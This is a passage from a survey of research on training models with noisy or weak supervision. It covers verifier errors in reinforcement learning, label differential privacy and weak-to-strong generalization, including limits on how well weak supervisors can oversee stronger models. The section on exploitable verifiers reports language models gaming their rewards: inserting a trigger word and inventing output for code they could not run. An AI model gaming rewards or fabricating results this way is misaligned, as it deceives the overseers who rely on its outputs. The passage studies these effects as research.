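The model improved when J was positive and barely changed when it was zero. The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J isn't the only factor. Most of the model's early answers are wrong, so accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones. If 12.8 percent of answers are correct, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70 percent of the wrong ones gives only about 17 percent of its rewards to correct answers, while one that rejects 70 percent of correct answers and all wrong ones rewards only correct answers.

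With a verifier only slightly worse than chance (J = −0.1), the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that very long answers may have contributed, because the training software gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds the length limit, which lowers J further. Still, a developer who can't tell whether a verifier is slightly better or slightly worse than chance risks losing most of the model's ability as well as wasting computing time.

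Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as J is positive. The predicted speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. It depends on J rather than J squared because the theory describes average progress over very small steps, in which random fluctuations cancel. The experiment ended after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. It also used a single set of problems, so it can't show how many more problems would compensate for a lower J.

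More data may not always compensate for a weak verifier. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training then settles where the effect of the verifier's rewards balances the penalty. When the penalty is strong, the final improvement is roughly proportional to J, however long training lasts. Ignoring changes in the spread of the rewards, a verifier with J = 0.02 would produce about a fiftieth of the improvement of a perfect verifier (J = 1), unless the developer weakened the penalty.

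Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found very different tolerances for random errors. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on a set of mathematics problems when the verifier reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of training questions. It reached 75.85 percent with a correct verifier and learned nothing when 50 percent of verdicts were reversed. The 40 percent noise removed only about 5 percent of the gain, although under the law, each reward from this noisy verifier is worth a twenty-fifth of a correct one. This may be because the model had far more training questions than it needed, or because it mostly learned to use abilities it already had.

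In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of questions reversed. The inverse-square law does not explain this. J is 0.4 at that rate, so correct answers still earn higher rewards on average, and the failure must come from how the model trains on those rewards.

The loss also depends on how the errors are distributed. When Plesner and colleagues, another group in the review, reversed all the rewards for up to 15 percent of questions, the model's score fell by at most 2 percentage points. When they reversed 10 percent of individual rewards, it fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and learns only from differences between their rewards. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal. But if each reward has a 10 percent chance of reversal, there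 is a 57 percent chance that at least one wrong answer looks better than another, and the model learns from a comparison that contains no information.

Random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in a study by El Mansouri and colleagues. Part of this drop may have come from leaving out a standard limit on how much the model can change in one step. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the score with random flips by about 6 points.

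### Label privacy, where the noise is deliberate

Some organizations flip labels on purpose to protect people's privacy. Under *label differential privacy*, changing one person's label can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^p, where e is 2.718… and a smaller p means more privacy. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the formal definition. *Randomized response* satisfies this definition by flipping each binary label with probability 1/(1+e^p).

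When p is small, the advantage is about p/2, so the law predicts that it takes about 4/p² noisy labels to replace one correct label. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) derives the same dependence on p for estimating an average from randomized responses. At p = 0.1, the noise rate is 47.5 percent, and it takes about 400 noisy labels to replace a correct one. The labels in the preference and verifier experiments were much further from chance.

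*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) includes a test at this setting. The researchers trained a model built from decision trees on 800,000 examples to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement. Only about 3 percent of people clicked, so always predicting "no click" would be 97 percent accurate. The researchers therefore measured log loss, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. Lower is better, and giving everyone the same 3 percent chance of clicking scores 0.135.

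| Privacy parameter p | Noise rate | Log loss, uncorrected | Log loss, corrected for flips | Value of the 800,000 labels, in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0% | 0.123 | 0.123 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.129 | 0.126 | 484,000 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.204 | 0.151 | 111,000 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.360 | 0.177 | 24,500 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.651 | 0.646 | 230 |

Because clicks are rare, the values in the last column are lower than 800,000 × (1−2η)², which would be about 2,000 in the bottom row. When one answer is rare, a small share of wrong labels overall can make up a large share of the labels giving that answer, as in the search for a six-minute window. At p = 4, fewer than 2 percent of all labels are wrong, but 37 percent of the "click" labels are. The calculation multiplies n(1−2η)² by the variance of a correct label and divides by the variance of a noisy one. A yes-or-no label that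 is yes with probability r has variance r(1−r). If clicks and non-clicks were equally common, the two variances would be equal and the formula would reduce to the usual law.

The models did even worse than this loss of information requires. At p = 2 and below, no private method beat the constant guess. At p = 1 and p = 0.1, the uncorrected models scored the same as one that ignores everything about the advertisement and predicts the noisy click rate for everyone, 28 and 48 percent respectively. The noisy labels were good enough to estimate the true click rate. At p = 0.1, reversing the noise in the overall average gives an estimate of 3 percent, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Predicting a rate that is off by one standard error for everyone would score about 0.137, while the corrected model scored much worse, at 0.646.

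This test comes close to one half, but it doesn't measure how many more examples the noise requires, because the number of examples is fixed, the answers are very unbalanced, and the training method fails while the labels still carry information. For language models, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) also reports that randomized response on preferences severely degrades performance, even with moderate privacy.

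Image classifiers have learned from labels close to chance. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network still recognized more than 90 percent of test digits. They found that noisier labels required a larger dataset, and that the increase was related to the ratio of random to correct labels.

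With ten possible digits, though, a random label is right 10 percent of the time, so about 10.9 percent of all the labels were correct, while each wrong digit got about 9.9 percent. The correct digit only has to receive more labels than each of the others. Because the random labels are spread over ten digits instead of two, the variance of the difference between two digits' counts is about a fifth of what it would be in a two-way task. A two-way task with the same ratio of random to correct labels would therefore need roughly five times as many labels.

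Randomized response with ten classes and p = 0.1 also leaves about 10.9 percent of labels correct. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* mentions models with this level of privacy that recognized over 80 percent of their training images. But other private training methods don't just flip labels, so this figure doesn't measure how random flips affect learning.

### Many poor labels or a few good ones?

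In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose varied the numbers of weak and correct labels under a fixed budget. Their tasks were questions about language with two possible answers, such as choosing a plausible ending for a passage. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which learned each task from 8,000 correct labels and then labeled up to 50,500 new examples. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

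A correct label cost $1 in an imaginary currency. When weak labels cost $0.10, the student did best with weak labels alone on budgets up to $64, with many weak labels followed by some correct ones at $256 to $512, and with correct labels alone from $1,024.

The next table shows how the price of a weak label changes this. It gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks, with the share of weak labels in brackets. The students in the table were trained with an additional loss term that encourages confident answers, but students trained without it had similar results.

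| Budget | Weak labels at $0.50 | Weak labels at $0.10 | Weak labels at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 50% (none) | 59% (all) | 69% (all) |
| $65 | 54% (90%) | 69% (all) | 75% (all) |
| $257 | 61% (90%) | 76% (all) | 76% (90%) |
| $1,025 | 81% (none) | 82% (90%) | 82% (90%) |
| $4,097 | 86% (none) | 86% (none) | 86% (none) |

Cheap weak labels help most when the budget is small. With a budget of $65, reducing their price from $0.50 to $0.01 raises accuracy from 54 to 75 percent. With $4,097, their price doesn't matter, because the best choice is to buy no weak labels.

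If label errors were random flips, the choice between weak and correct labels wouldn't depend on the budget. Weak labels at $0.10 would be the better buy if they were more than about 66 percent accurate. The threshold would be 85 percent at $0.50 and 55 percent at $0.01. One of Mallen and Belrose's experiments, on exam questions, used weak labels that cost $0.10 and were 70.2 percent accurate. With random flips, ten of these would be worth 1.6 correct labels and cost $1, the same as one correct label, so a developer should never buy correct ones. But for GPT-4o-mini, correct labels were better at every budget tested, and about ten were enough for 92 percent accuracy.

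Adding more weak labels also stopped improving accuracy. A budget of $257 buys about 2,600 weak labels at $0.10 each and ten times as many at $0.01, but the student's accuracy was 76 percent in both cases. With correct labels, it reached 86 percent. The supervisor was a real model whose mistakes followed patterns, and a student can learn those patterns too. If the labels had been flipped at random instead, the student would have kept improving. More weak labels did help in a toy experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), where the student only matched its weak supervisor after 75 labels but became almost perfect after 20,000.

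### The untested range

None of these experiments deliberately trained a language model on two-way labels or rewards that were above 50 but below 60 percent accurate. The flipped-preference studies stop at 60 percent, and Lv and colleagues go from 60 straight to 50. Rad and colleagues go from J = 0.3, equivalent to 65 percent accuracy, to J = 0. The advertising test reached 52.5 percent, but it used decision trees and one of the answers was rare, and no experiment tested 51 percent.

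The range is untested partly because testing it takes a lot of data, but large enough datasets now exist. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, on 32 to 1 million labels. They varied the number of labels and the language model's size, but not the labels' accuracy. One task was to separate equal numbers of true and false statements. Probe error is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0.5.

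As the number of labels grows, the error on this task falls from 0.5 toward a minimum that depends on the language model. A probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, needs 240 labels to get halfway to its minimum of 0.056. A probe on the smallest, with 0.5 billion, needs 8,200 labels to get halfway to its minimum of 0.18. Replacing the number of labels in the two probes' error curves with n(1−2η)² predicts their error after training on n = 1,000,000 labels, each flipped with probability η.

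| Accuracy of the million labels | Worth in correct labels | Predicted error, 0.5 billion parameters | Predicted error, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40,000 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 55% | 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 51% | 400 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

With the largest model, labels that are 60 percent accurate would work almost as well as correct ones. An experiment that tested no lower accuracy would therefore suggest that noise barely affects the student, even if the law were exactly right. The effect of the noise would become obvious only between 55 and 51 percent.

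## What if the supervisor's errors are not random flips?

Two inspectors with the same accuracy can teach the official very different rules. Suppose each is right about 51 percent of travelers. The first flips each label with probability 0.49. The second is always right about travelers with soft luggage, who make up 51 percent, and always wrong about those with hard suitcases. Suppose the official has unlimited labels and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. She learns the correct rule from the first inspector. She learns the second inspector's own rule if it is among the rules she considers, and she stays wrong about 49 percent of travelers however many labels she collects.

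The second inspector's rule also takes far fewer examples to learn, because his labels contain no randomness. With a million candidate rules, 169 travelers are enough to learn a rule that agrees with his on 90 percent of travelers. Learning the correct rule equally well from the first inspector takes 843,000, by the Chernoff bound. So accuracy alone doesn't determine how many labels the official needs, or whether any number would be enough.

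### Mixing fixed mistakes with random ones

A supervisor can make both kinds of error. Suppose an inspector follows a rule that is wrong about a fraction b of travelers, then flips each answer with probability η. His label is correct if he makes neither mistake or both, so its advantage is (1−2b)(1−2η). Collecting more labels averages out the flips but leaves b unchanged. Every inspector in the next table is right 51 percent of the time, and the official's class contains each inspector's rule.

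| Travelers the inspector's rule gets wrong | Random flips on top | Official's accuracy with unlimited labels | 1/(1−2η)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 100% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 48.75% | 90% | 1,600 |
| 25% | 48% | 75% | 625 |
| 40% | 45% | 60% | 100 |
| 49% | 0% | 51% | 1 |

The last column shows roughly how many of the inspector's labels are worth one label that follows his own rule without error. The official learns the rule from fewer labels when the rule is worse.

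She can detect the problem by checking how well her rule predicts the inspector's future labels. A perfect rule would match 51 percent of them. If hers matches more, some of those matches must be mistakes she has copied. Burns and colleagues saw this in language models. Students trained in the simplest way often matched noticeably more of the supervisor's labels than were correct.

### A wrong rule that fits the labels better

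A supervisor can mislead the student without mislabeling an input every time. In the violin example adapted from Angluin and Laird, the inspector mislabels 60 percent of the violin carriers, who are a tenth of all travelers, and 48 percent of the rest. The correct rule, "stop everyone", therefore disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels, while "stop everyone except violin carriers" fits them better, disagreeing with 47.2 percent.

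Learning the mistake also takes less data than learning the correct part. A majority vote reliably follows the labels' lean on violin carriers after about 65 of their labels, which takes about 650 travelers in total. For everyone else, the lean is a fifth as large, so the vote needs about 1,700 labels, or about 1,900 travelers.

Angluin and Laird contrast their goal with that of the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who had studied noise that varies with the input. Vapnik wanted the rule that best describes the labels, and that rule lets the violin carriers through. The two goals coincide when no input has a flip probability above one half, a condition that Massart and Nédélec's rates rely on.

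Without that condition, a flexible student with unlimited labels learns the right answer only for inputs where the supervisor is right more than half the time. This can make the student much less accurate than its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is right 69 percent of the time on a tenth of inputs and 49 percent of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 51 percent, but the student's is 10 percent.

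An AI supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question is a more extreme case, because its error probability on each input is either 0 or 1. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the usual noise models don't fit such a supervisor, since no random process corrupts its labels. A student flexible enough to fit every answer would reproduce the supervisor's errors. In practice, students are often more accurate than their supervisors, so something must stop them from copying all the errors.

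### Comparing real mistakes with random flips

Burns and colleagues tested this by varying the type of error while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. In one experiment, they took internal features from a model in the GPT-4 family as it read science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could copy the supervisor exactly. They trained supervisors on 10,000 correct answers and had them label another 13,000 questions.

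The students improved little on these supervisors. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, the students became substantially more accurate than the labels they learned from. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The students removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, reaching about the accuracy that supervisor had without the flips, as the table of inspectors would predict.

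A second experiment used several language tasks and six sets of labels with identical accuracy. One set came from a real weak model. The researchers made the other five by flipping correct labels, either at random or on one kind of question: the longest, the shortest, those a strong model was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. The students' accuracy varied widely between the sets. It often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but students quickly learned the errors when they were on the longest questions. Results with the real weak model's labels fell in between, as students often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes.

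The third experiment added a sentence to each question that revealed the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. The average share of the performance gap that the students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. On the original questions, an extra loss term that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor, had raised this share to about 0.8. With the supervisor's answer revealed, the share reached only 0.046 with the same loss term.

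Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did in the main experiments. Burns and colleagues suspect that this trend may not hold for much more capable models, which could be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. They also point out that with infinite data, a student trained simply to fit the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students had limited data and brief training, but many still trained past the point where they were most accurate. On the language tasks, stopping at that point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying it requires correct labels.

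*Strength from Weakness* (2020), an earlier study of images, also compared the two kinds of error at nearly equal accuracy. One set of weak labels came from a neural network that was 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The other set kept each correct label with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaced it with a random one, which left about 91 percent correct. The students also had n correct labels, and the number of weak labels grew as n². Their error fell as n^−0.97 with the network's labels and n^−0.81 with the random errors, compared with about n^−0.45 without weak labels.

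So the network's mistakes did no more harm than random ones here, and perhaps less. The correct labels may explain the difference from Burns and colleagues' results, because they let the student unlearn mistakes that follow a pattern. Labels that are 90 percent accurate are also far from chance.

A student seems to gain less from a supervisor whose mistakes it would have made anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar supervisors' and students' errors were before training, and found a correlation of −0.85 between that similarity and the student's gain. Part of this correlation arises because similar models tend to have similar accuracy, which leaves the student less room to improve. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12 percent of the remaining variation.

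### Verifiers with a pattern to exploit

In reinforcement learning, the model's own behavior can make a supervisor less accurate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could check every answer exactly and control the verifier's errors. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent delayed learning but hardly changed the final result, in line with Rad and colleagues' theory.

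Rejecting correct answers in a systematic way also only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. One accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had nothing left to learn from and stopped improving. Another accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound arithmetic and stalled below the accuracy they reached with a perfect verifier. When it was "python", they began writing code they couldn't run and inventing its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

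The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A verifier that wrongly accepts answers containing an unusual word can look almost perfect until the model discovers the word, because few early answers contain it. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse. Another accepted errors on both sides, and so made strictly more mistakes, but caused only a plateau. J, which summarizes a verifier with random errors, is therefore a poor guide when a model can learn to trigger the errors.

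### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Lang and colleagues derived a limit on the student's error that applies when copying the supervisor's mistakes makes the student fit the labels worse overall. They call two inputs *neighbors* if they should get the same answer, such as two paraphrases of a movie review. A student is *robust* on an input if it gives the same answer to that input and all its neighbors. If a robust student copies a wrong label, it must also give the wrong answer to any correctly labeled neighbors, so it no longer fits their labels.

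This works only if wrongly labeled inputs have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Lang and colleagues call this condition *expansion* and measure it with a number c. The condition applies to every sufficiently large set of correctly labeled inputs that some student in the class gets right robustly. If such a set contains a fraction x of all correctly labeled inputs, its neighbors must include more than a fraction cx of the wrongly labeled ones.

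Consider inputs that share the same correct answer. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on them, D the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and R the fraction of inputs where the student isn't robust. The student's true error is then at most

D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αR/(1−2α)

Suppose the student is perfect, so it disagrees with the supervisor exactly when the supervisor is wrong and D = α. If it is also robust everywhere and c is 1, the formula guarantees an error of at most α/2. That is 5 percent for a supervisor with 90 percent accuracy and 24.5 percent for one with 51 percent accuracy. Even near chance, the theorem can promise a student that is much better than its supervisor, but the conditions become very hard to meet:

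| Condition | Supervisor 90% accurate | Supervisor 51% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Error added if the student isn't robust on 1% of inputs | 0.25 points | 49 points |
| Smallest c for which the theorem covers a perfect student | any | 0.987 |
| Expansion must hold for sets larger than some fraction below | 60% | 1.5% |

As α approaches one half, the first figure grows without limit and the last shrinks to zero. Correct labels then barely outnumber wrong ones, so a student can copy many of the supervisor's errors while being only slightly inconsistent. The bound also takes D as given for the whole population of inputs, and doesn't show how many labels the student needs to reach that level of agreement.

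Lang and colleagues checked the conditions on IMDb movie reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The rule was wrong about 11 percent of the negative reviews it labeled and 33 percent of the positive ones. The student used a pretrained model's representation of each review. For negative reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated c at about 0.85. The bound on the student's error was 5 percent, and its highest error over five runs was 4 percent. For positive reviews, c was only about 0.5. The bound was 37 percent, and the student's highest error was 35 percent, slightly worse than its supervisor's.

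The choice of student also matters. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", fit every label and learn nothing else.

### Learning hard cases from easy ones

A student can also outperform its supervisor if some inputs contain two patterns that each indicate the answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) studies inputs that contain an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both, and a supervisor that can detect only easy patterns. When an input contains both, the supervisor labels it using the easy pattern, and the student can learn from that label how the hard pattern relates to the answer. The student can then predict the answer for inputs that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor's labels are too noisy to learn from directly. If too few inputs contain both, the student may fail to learn the hard pattern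 and may even get worse at using the easy one.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves a version of this for simple image-recognition networks, with a supervisor that is right exactly half the time on inputs that contain only hard patterns. But the proof requires that inputs with both easy and hard patterns outnumber those with only hard ones. Hard-only inputs can therefore make up at most half of the total, so a supervisor that gets everything else right is at least 75 percent accurate. The proof doesn't cover such a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy, because 98 percent of its inputs would have to be hard-only and at most 2 percent could have both kinds of pattern.

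The benefit can also disappear with too much training. With plentiful data, the student in the paper became almost perfect while its predictions still differed from many of its training labels. After further training made it fit all of those labels, its error returned to nearly the supervisor's level.

### A teacher that is almost guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives a theoretical result for a supervisor whose accuracy approaches 50 percent as the problem grows. Wu and Sahai require that the student be able to imitate the supervisor perfectly, which excludes independent random flips. They consider such flips an easier case because the student may be unable to represent them.

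In their model, each input has many independent, normally distributed features, and the correct answer is the sign of one of them. That feature belongs to a small favored group with more variance than the rest (a spiked Gaussian model). The teacher and the student have different versions of the features, and the favored group stands out more in the student's. The teacher trains on n correct labels, then labels m new inputs for the student. The teacher and the student each have more features than training labels, so many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and each uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

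Wu and Sahai express every quantity as a power of n. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favored, and the favored ones account for a fraction n^−q of the total variance. The teacher has its own exponents, p′, q′ and r′. Its accuracy tends to 50 percent if p′ + 1 < 2(q′ + r′). When the number of weak labels is m = n^u, the student's accuracy tends to 100 percent if

u > q′ + r′ − min(1−r, p + 1 − 2(q+r))

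and to 50 percent if u is below this threshold. (The theorem also sets upper limits on u.) The number of weak labels therefore decides which phase the student is in, and the structure of the two models' features decides where the boundary lies.

Suppose that n is 10,000, with p = 2, q = 1.1 and r = 0.2 for the student and p′ = 1.5, q′ = 1.2 and r′ = 0.2 for the teacher. The student has 100 million features and the teacher has a million, each with six favored ones. A favored feature has about 630 times the variance of an ordinary one for the student, but only 2.5 times for the teacher. The threshold is u = 1, or 10,000 weak labels. With correct labels, the threshold would be u = 0.6, or about 250 labels.

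These thresholds describe growth rates without constants, so they don't give the accuracy at any particular size. When features greatly outnumber labels, finding the smallest weights that fit the labels is nearly the same as averaging, so we can adapt the earlier calculation for the averaging student. This gives an accuracy of about 56 percent for the teacher, and for the student about 73 percent with 10,000 weak labels and 84 percent with 100,000.

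The student does better because the teacher's mistakes come from a million ordinary features, each with a tiny influence on its answers. The decisive feature influences the teacher only slightly more than any one of them, but it is so prominent in the student's version that the student learns it first.

### Comparing the result with the inverse-square law

In the averaging calculation, about 330 correct labels would also bring the student to 73 percent accuracy, so it takes about 30 weak labels to replace each correct one. If the teacher's errors were random flips at the same rate, it would take nearly 70, according to the formula 1/(1−2η)². The teacher's labels are more useful than randomly flipped ones because its mistakes are more common when the decisive feature is close to zero, where a wrong label has less effect on the average.

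The calculation still follows an inverse-square law near chance, for the same reason as under random flips. Wu and Sahai's threshold grows faster in this example. Their theorem puts the number of weak labels per correct label at a rate of n^0.4, while the inverse square of the teacher's advantage in the averaging calculation grows only as n^0.3.

With this kind of teacher, more labels help only up to a point. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the teacher once it has many more labels than features, which in the example means well over 100 million labels. Its accuracy would then fall back toward 56 percent. They also expect that imitation could begin with far fewer labels if the teacher's mistakes depended on features moderately prominent for the student.

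Wu and Sahai also show that a student trained on enough weak labels can sometimes succeed when it would have failed with the n correct labels that trained the teacher, because the number of weak labels, m, can be much larger than n. In their simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with m, without a sudden jump. They argue that real tasks would also show a smaller change, because the correct answer rarely depends on a single prominent feature.

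### Choosing a supervisor without correct answers

If a supervisor's value depends on which mistakes the student will copy, a developer would want to predict those mistakes before training. Li and Cai found that two supervisors with equal error produced different students. They also proved that developers can't always make this prediction from unlabeled data, even with an unlimited amount.

One example has three features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. If the correct answer is u/2 + v, training raises the average squared error from 3.25 for the supervisor to 4.25 for the student. If the correct answer is −u/2 − v, training reduces the error from 11.25 to 8.25.

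The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both worlds. The student loses v in both, but the supervisor had v right in the first world and backwards in the second. In at least one of the two worlds, any method that doesn't use correct labels must be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps. The correct answers in the two worlds are opposites, so this is related to the earlier problem of telling 49 percent accuracy from 51.

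A few correct labels can resolve the ambiguity. Li and Cai showed that when a developer is choosing how to weight several supervisors, the number of correct labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. With two supervisors, the developer has to estimate only one unknown quantity, even if the student has thousands of features. The result applies to students that learn linearly from numerical labels, and Li and Cai note that it does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning.

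### Bias that more weak labels can't remove

Some training methods retain an error no matter how much data they receive from the weak supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proved this for a setting in which a strong model already contains several concepts, such as different personas, and the developer wants it to use a particular one. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept imperfectly, and its errors don't average out because they are part of how it expresses the concept.

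In the first analysis, the student trains directly on the weak labels, combined with data from the original strong model. As both datasets grow, the student's behavior approaches a mixture of the weak model's errors and the strong model's original behavior. Changing the balance between the datasets changes the mixture but generally leaves some error.

The second method, *label refinement*, has the strong model rewrite the weak labels before training. Given some of the supervisor's answers as examples, the model infers which concept they illustrate and produces better answers. This can remove much of the error, but the model usually still gives some weight to the wrong concepts, and generating more rewritten labels reproduces the same bias.

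Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge to the correct answer. It learns what each concept looks like from the strong model's own output and uses the weak labels only to identify which concept the developer wants. The student then learns the strong model's version of that concept, so the supervisor's errors never enter the training data. They call the procedure idealized and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

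They tried a simplified version on GPT-4o-mini to teach it a persona that four smaller models had demonstrated. Training directly on the smaller models' answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. For the third method, they sorted the original GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters and trained the model on the cluster closest to the smaller models' answers. It adopted the persona without becoming less accurate.

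This approach can work even when the weak labels contain large errors, as long as the supervisor's version of the right concept is closer to the strong model's version than to any other concept. If the supervisor's version is closer to another concept, the procedure will select that one, and more weak labels will only make the wrong choice more certain.
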